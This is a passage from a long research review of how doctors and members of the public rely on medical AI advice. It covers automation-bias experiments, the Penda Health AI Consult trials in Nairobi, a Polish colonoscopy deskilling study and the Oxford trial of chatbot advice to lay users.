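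| | First experiment: "high" | First experiment: "low" | Second experiment: "high" | Second experiment: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness as physicians judged it | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

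Following the labels also hid the evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. Because more of the "high" patients got the drug, about 19 of the 30 would have recovered, compared with 14 of the "low" patients. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. The same thing can happen on a ward when doctors treat the patients an algorithm favours and then judge the algorithm by how those patients do.

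The AI caused only some of the physicians' errors. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, which may explain why the physicians in the second experiment rated the drug at 47 even for "low" patients. The labels account for the further 20 points.

Vinas and colleagues also consider whether the physicians were simply being sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental. That is a reasonable defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes and should have based on how the patients did.

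### Why doctors accept wrong advice

One cause is anchoring, the pull that a number or an answer exerts on a person's own estimate. Psychologists measure it by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, they have moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 0.5. The weight ranges from 0, if the person ignores the advice, to 1, if they adopt it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk gave it about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as accurate as the person. Anchoring becomes harmful when the advice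 is less accurate or less independent than that but still gets the same weight.

Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts judge the same 20 images twice, two weeks apart, and showed them the AI's estimates only the second time. They got the 7% reversal rate mentioned earlier by counting the judgements that were right at first but became wrong after incorrect advice. This method compares experts with themselves, so differences in skill between groups cannot distort the result. But someone who repeats an estimate after two weeks will sometimes get it wrong even without advice, so the AI probably did not cause every reversal.

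The experts judged half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence after seeing the advice is a poor sign that the doctor has checked it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among radiology residents. When they changed the category of a mammogram, they often said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

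The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. The participants weren't doctors, but medical software also often makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. A prescribing screen that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it makes it easier for a tired doctor to agree.

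People with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer wrong labels in that experiment. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that the more sceptical half of those surveyed changed more labels, including some that had been right, but were more accurate overall, though more than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey. Vinas and colleagues expected the same pattern among physicians but did not find it. Neither attitudes to AI nor trust in the particular system significantly affected whom the physicians treated. Their study of 105 physicians could have missed a modest effect, but the labels swayed enthusiasts and sceptics alike, so choosing sceptical doctors to supervise an AI would probably not be enough.

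Fluent explanations are a particular worry with chatbots. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, assessed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that these explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points measured from the same baseline, the explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, but medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did.

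The Pakistan trial seems to contradict the result for physicians, possibly because its participants chose when to consult the chatbot. They may have consulted it mainly when they were unsure, and so had little knowledge of their own to check its answers against.

Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy under both labels, so some of this deference is not specific to AI.

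### Good advice that doctors ignored

Appropriate reliance also requires accepting good advice, and doctors often fail to do that. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used the model may have gained so little partly because they were not skilled at asking it questions.

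In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked physicians questions about a patient with chest pain, then showed them advice from GPT-4 and let them change their answers. Many did, and their answers became more accurate. Willingness to revise had caused harm in the planted-error experiments, but it helped here because the advice was mostly good. A remedy for automation bias therefore has to make doctors more selective about which advice they accept, because they will lose some of the benefit if they only become more suspicious.

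### Deciding before seeing the advice

If anchoring is a cause, doctors should do better when they commit to an answer first. The *Nature Medicine* study supports this. According to Columbia DBMI, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

However, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no overall advantage in having physicians decide before seeing the AI's opinion. They gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on where they differed. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the AI-first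 group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The two studies are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI averaged 87% working alone, so a physician who deferred to it usually gained. Physicians who decide first gain slightly less from good advice but are better protected from bad advice. Even in this favourable setting, when physicians who had decided first consulted the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

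The trial also showed that when the doctor answers first, the AI can repeat the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them, but in only 3% when it had not. This repetition makes the AI's list a poor second opinion and may give the doctor false confidence. The software should therefore complete its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

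### Confidence signals, explanations and training

Another approach is to tell doctors which advice to doubt. In a follow-up to the Pakistan trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. All had training on language models, which lasted at least ten hours according to the trial's Decentrialz entry. Half saw the advice alone. The other half also saw two cues, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was a score and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

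The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six vignettes, so the physicians could not have raised their scores simply by distrusting everything. The gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different comparisons. Since the physicians received both cues together, it is unclear which one worked.

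The result may also be too favourable. Three other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer, but they may do worse with errors that arise naturally, because language models learn from similar text and can make the same mistake. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and the physician would have even less reason to check it. A trial that used a model's own errors would be a fairer test.

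Software can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm overall but more false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition the patient had. They may have taken the missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the absence of a sepsis alert may reassure a doctor.

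Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists made more accurate diagnoses when they saw an AI's reasons along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone, and the gain did not depend on their experience. But the higher average accuracy could come entirely from cases in which the AI was right. The *Nature Medicine* study separated right from wrong advice, and its results for laypeople show why that matters, since an explanation helps people who know enough to find the flaw in it.

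*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a chatbot when they also receive AI training. It is less clear whether training also helps them catch errors. Everyone in the Pakistan trial had taken the 20-hour course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. Lessons on automation bias only partly helped Skitka's students. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for relying on a training course as their main safeguard.

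### Small samples, written cases and frequent errors

These experiments were small, which weakens some results more than others. Chance is very unlikely to have produced a 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists, and the Pakistan trial's confidence interval excludes any loss smaller than 8 points. The benefit of the traffic lights is less certain, since the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. Small samples also make it hard to know whether volunteers from a few institutions resemble other doctors.

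Critics also doubt that people behave normally when nothing is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used online workers who were paid to finish quickly and knew little about the task. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four other studies that used experts found none. This is a serious objection to applying the results of the 2,784-person experiment to hospitals. It applies less to the mammography and Pakistan results, because the professionals in those studies did a version of their own work and still made many errors.

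A doctor working from a vignette cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. *Trust or Verify?*, the Pakistan trial's protocol, calls its approach "naturalistic" and argues that the findings should apply directly to clinical work, where mental demands build up. The trial is more realistic than many experiments because it has a time limit and lets doctors choose whether to use ChatGPT. But in practice, doctors might check its advice more carefully because they fear harming a real patient, or less carefully if they have 30 patients waiting.

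The error rate is the least realistic feature of these experiments. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main mammography set and half of the advice in the flawed arm in Pakistan, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. If wrong advice lowers performance by 28 points on each affected case, as the rough calculation above suggests, it lowers the average by 14 points when half of the advice is wrong but by only 1.4 points when 5% is wrong. The experiments therefore exaggerate how often patients would suffer from wrong advice. But people catch fewer errors in a system that is usually right, so doctors may follow a rare bad recommendation even more readily than the participants did.

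Some researchers think that studies like these measure the wrong thing. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust and reliance often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians. Rodman and Zwaan (2026), in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, would ask whether the doctor and the AI together reason better than the doctor alone. That is the right test for deciding whether to use a tool, but it is not enough for deciding how to supervise one. As in the earlier joint-accuracy example, the pair can do better on average while the doctor becomes much worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

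These experiments also last only hours, or a few weeks at most, while a doctor may use the same software for years. Wang and Baiocchi define two effects that only longer studies can measure. The habituation effect is the difference in results between a doctor who has had the aid all along and one who is seeing it for the first time. The skilling effect is the difference in results between a doctor who has just lost the aid after a period of use and one who never had it, and a negative value would be evidence of deskilling. To measure both, they propose randomising when each doctor starts and stops using the aid, with some doctors using it throughout and others never.

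## AI aids in routine care: clinics in Nairobi and colonoscopy in Poland

Two field studies from the summer of 2025 followed clinicians who used an AI aid in ordinary work for several months. In Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when a language model checked their notes. In Poland, experienced specialists working without their aid found fewer precancerous growths than they had before it was introduced. Both results could be right, though they seem to conflict, because the Polish result is about working without an aid after getting used to one.

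### A check that runs in the background

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to consult. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added reminders based on decision trees to its medical records software. Within a year, with other improvements also under way, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which gave feedback from a language model when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice.

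The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply takes under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the decision remains theirs.

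Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It also had to limit red alerts to prevent alert fatigue. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, but Penda relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history.

### Fewer errors in the notes

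Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version at 15 of the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to get it. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 of the study's visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. The software also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

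A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from 1 March.

| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
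|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits is a large effect, possible partly because errors were so common. The figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Even when AI Consult's last verdict on the treatment was green, they found an error 34% of the time, so a clinician who takes green as proof that the treatment is right could easily make an omission error. Some of these errors were probably differences of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

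The study did not show that patients recovered better with the AI. When Penda phoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

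Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died in cases where its alerts might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The infant's clinician had AI Consult, which produced several red alerts, but the software did not display alerts reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

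### The effort to get clinicians to act

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who could see the alerts initially left the final alert red in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see them. Penda made the software faster and more reliable, then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others. It also told clinicians how often they left visits "in red" and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group that could not see the alerts.

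Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so more agreement probably meant better care. But its measure counts every unresolved red alert against the clinician, including those the clinician was right to reject. This encourages clinicians to agree with alerts even when the alerts are wrong, and gives those with a poor ranking a reason to change a good prescription.

OpenAI sells the model, so it had an interest in the result, and it also funded the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, so they could hardly have favoured it deliberately. But they saw only the written records, which is a bigger weakness. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. Some of the improvement, especially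 in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

### The randomised follow-up

A second trial at Penda, published in June 2026, examined patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

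The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

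The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% in the other. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group saw more patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Still, a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and later simulations indicated that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

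Two weeks is also a short time to see the benefit of a better diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with a missed heart defect might well seem fine 14 days later and count as a success.

The trial confirmed that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 records, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%.

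Clinicians here more often neglected good advice than accepted bad advice, which was the problem in the planted-error experiments. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so accepting bad advice can explain at most 42 of the 716 unjustified responses. Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have limited the tool's effect on patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

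### Finding polyps without the aid

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Computer-aided detection analyses the video as the doctor works and marks suspected polyps on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

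Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies performed without the marks. Four Polish centres had introduced detection software in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off by date. The researchers compared unaided procedures from about three months before the software was introduced with unaided procedures from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

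| | Before the software: unaided | After: unaided | After: with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 unaided colonoscopies. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this change was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas found, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

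Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of detection software because the unaided doctors in them had already become used to it. In the later period, the software seemed to add 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but endoscopists had scored higher than 25.3% before they had it.

### Was it deskilling?

A commentary published with the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. The study itself concluded only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. Nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

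The workload rose between the two periods, from 795 procedures to 1,382. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried endoscopists miss more, and the researchers could not rule out haste as an explanation because they had no data on how long each endoscopist spent looking while withdrawing the camera.

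Patients who had unaided procedures in the second period were also slightly younger than those in the first, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and a shift towards patients with fewer adenomas would also explain why even the aided rate was below the original 28.4%.

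Regression to the mean is another possibility, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. But the rate fell at all four centres, which would not be explained by one or two of them having a high initial rate by chance.

The researchers answered the objection that skills vary over time by arguing that experienced endoscopists would hardly change within a few months. But this argument also counts against deskilling, because doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp in three months, particularly when they were still doing 47% of their procedures without the software. A change in attention is more plausible. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes less when detection software was running. Someone used to waiting for marks on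 the screen may search less actively when none will appear. If that is the cause, the loss could quickly be reversed.

In December 2025 the journal published letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that when software reliably handles one part of the job, doctors shift their effort to other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees may never learn to search well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that randomised trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

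*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, found no such decline. It followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists who already had detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve in unaided procedures, and the rest showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. This study was not randomised either, and three years of experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill from using the software, but a large and lasting loss seems unlikely.

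A much larger American study supports the use of the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, where detection rose with the device among endoscopists of all skill levels. This finding does not settle the question of deskilling, which concerns what doctors can do without the aid.

The Nairobi study found signs of learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. Among the others, it stayed at 45% to 50%. If relying on the software to catch mistakes had made clinicians careless, their first drafts should have got worse. However, they may partly have learned to write notes that the software would not flag, and the study did not test them after taking the tool away.

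### Designing for both kinds of work

AI Consult responds after the clinician has written something, so the clinician still has to take a history and choose a diagnosis, whereas polyp detection marks the screen while the doctor is searching and so does part of the search. This difference in timing may help explain why the Nairobi clinicians' first attempts improved while the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, but the clinicians, tasks and measurements differed too much for the comparison to prove it.

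Having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the software's advice is easier in some tasks than in others. In colonoscopy, detection software could withhold its marks until the doctor had finished examining a section of bowel. The doctor would have to search the section unaided, but going back to check the marks would take time, and a polyp can be hard to find again. Developers would need to test whether the benefit of closer attention outweighed the polyps missed because of the delay. In primary care, a written diagnosis is easy to change, provided the advice arrives before the patient leaves for the pharmacy.

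van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software off, in simulation or routine work, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are the stronger proposal, because a hospital that measured only the combined detection rate might not notice a decline in unaided skill. The Polish endoscopists were already doing nearly half their procedures unaided, so if the software did cause their decline, routine practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Feedback on what they missed might have helped more.

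If the software raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, practising unaided on 1,000 real patients would leave about 81 more people with undetected adenomas. If the deskilling is real, using the software only occasionally could also leave a centre detecting fewer adenomas than before it had the software. A centre whose unaided rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% would have to use the software in about 74% of procedures to return to its original rate, assuming the same 8.1-point gain. Simulation avoids these risks to patients, though doctors may search more carefully when they know they are being tested.

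Penda could measure Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect fairly easily, because AI Consult can already run without showing its alerts. Penda could hide the alerts for a few weeks from randomly chosen clinicians who have used the tool for a year, and compare those clinicians with similar ones who have never had it. Penda's staff could watch the hidden alerts and step in if one pointed to a serious danger.

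## The Oxford trial: members of the public asking a chatbot what to do

The clinicians at Penda knew which symptoms to ask about, and AI Consult only checked what they had written. People who type symptoms into a chatbot at home don't have that training, and often nobody else sees the reply. A June poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that 29% of adults in the United States use AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. An earlier poll, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on urgency, cites a KFF finding that 41% of these users had a particular decision in mind. A major reason for asking was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised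 trial of how well chatbots help with that decision.

### Ten invented patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

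Participants chose one of five next steps (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance) and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on the right step for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

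The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

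The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right next step | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. Across all four groups, participants chose the right step 43.0% of the time (plus or minus 2.0 points), compared with 20% for random guessing. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the controls on this measure.

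The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and the control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out. *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes the chatbots as no better than Google, which is too favorable to them when it comes to naming conditions.

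The widely cited 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them was in naming conditions. The gap was only about 13 points in choosing the next step, which matters more to a patient. With Llama 3, that smaller gap was not statistically significant. Even if every participant had passed on every fact and followed the chatbot's advice exactly, they would have chosen the wrong next step more than 40% of the time.

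Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbot had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Given the Oxford result, such ratings are weak evidence that chatbots improve people's health decisions.

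### Where the right answer went missing

Some information was lost in each direction between the participant and the chatbot. With the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers at most 34.5% of the time.

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked and some unprompted. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.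 The Star overstates the researchers' findings when it says that user error accounted for about half of the mistakes. The researchers counted incomplete first messages in a small sample, and a doctor who received the gallstones message would have asked where the pain was.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model gave part of a US phone number and advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line, although the participant was in Britain.

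The last loss of correct suggestions happened when participants chose which conditions to list. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and a participant who copied out everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%. Unlike the doctors in the planted-error experiments, who accepted too much bad advice, these participants mostly failed to use good advice. Some may have been unwilling to type out a list for £2.25, which is another reason to give more weight to their choice of next step.

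Two participants spoke of the chatbot as if it were a person when they explained their choices. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' ratings of their own confidence were high, including those for all 23 emergencies they had classed as less urgent.

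### Two accounts of one headache

The student at the cinema had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. Two participants described the student's symptoms to GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, water and over-the-counter pain relief. The other wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and also mentioned the stiff neck and pain from the light. GPT-4o said it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and recommended immediate emergency care.

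"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the New York Times. Here the difference was medically important, because a severe headache that starts suddenly is the classic warning of this kind of bleed, and only the second participant mentioned that it was sudden. The first participant had been given the same fact but had no reason to think it important. The symptoms the first participant did report were still worrying, since a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. A follow-up question from GPT-4o could have established how quickly the headache came on. Instead, the chatbot gave reassuring advice based on incomplete information, and a real patient might have followed it and gone to bed.

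Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the newspaper that working out which details to give a chatbot takes a lot of experience. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a longer version of the same report, Bean asks whether it is partly the model's responsibility "to know what to ask". Bean's suggestion is more practical for a product that anyone can use, because a company can change its model but cannot train the public to take a medical history.

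### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often cite a model's scores on medical licensing questions as evidence that it is ready to give advice. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the same model for the same condition. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

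An exam question includes the facts that matter because a doctor has already selected them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first complaint and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

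The Oxford team told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it each scenario and let it consult the three models, for 300 conversations in all. This should come closer to real use than a test without a conversation, but the simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right step or all ten chose a wrong one.

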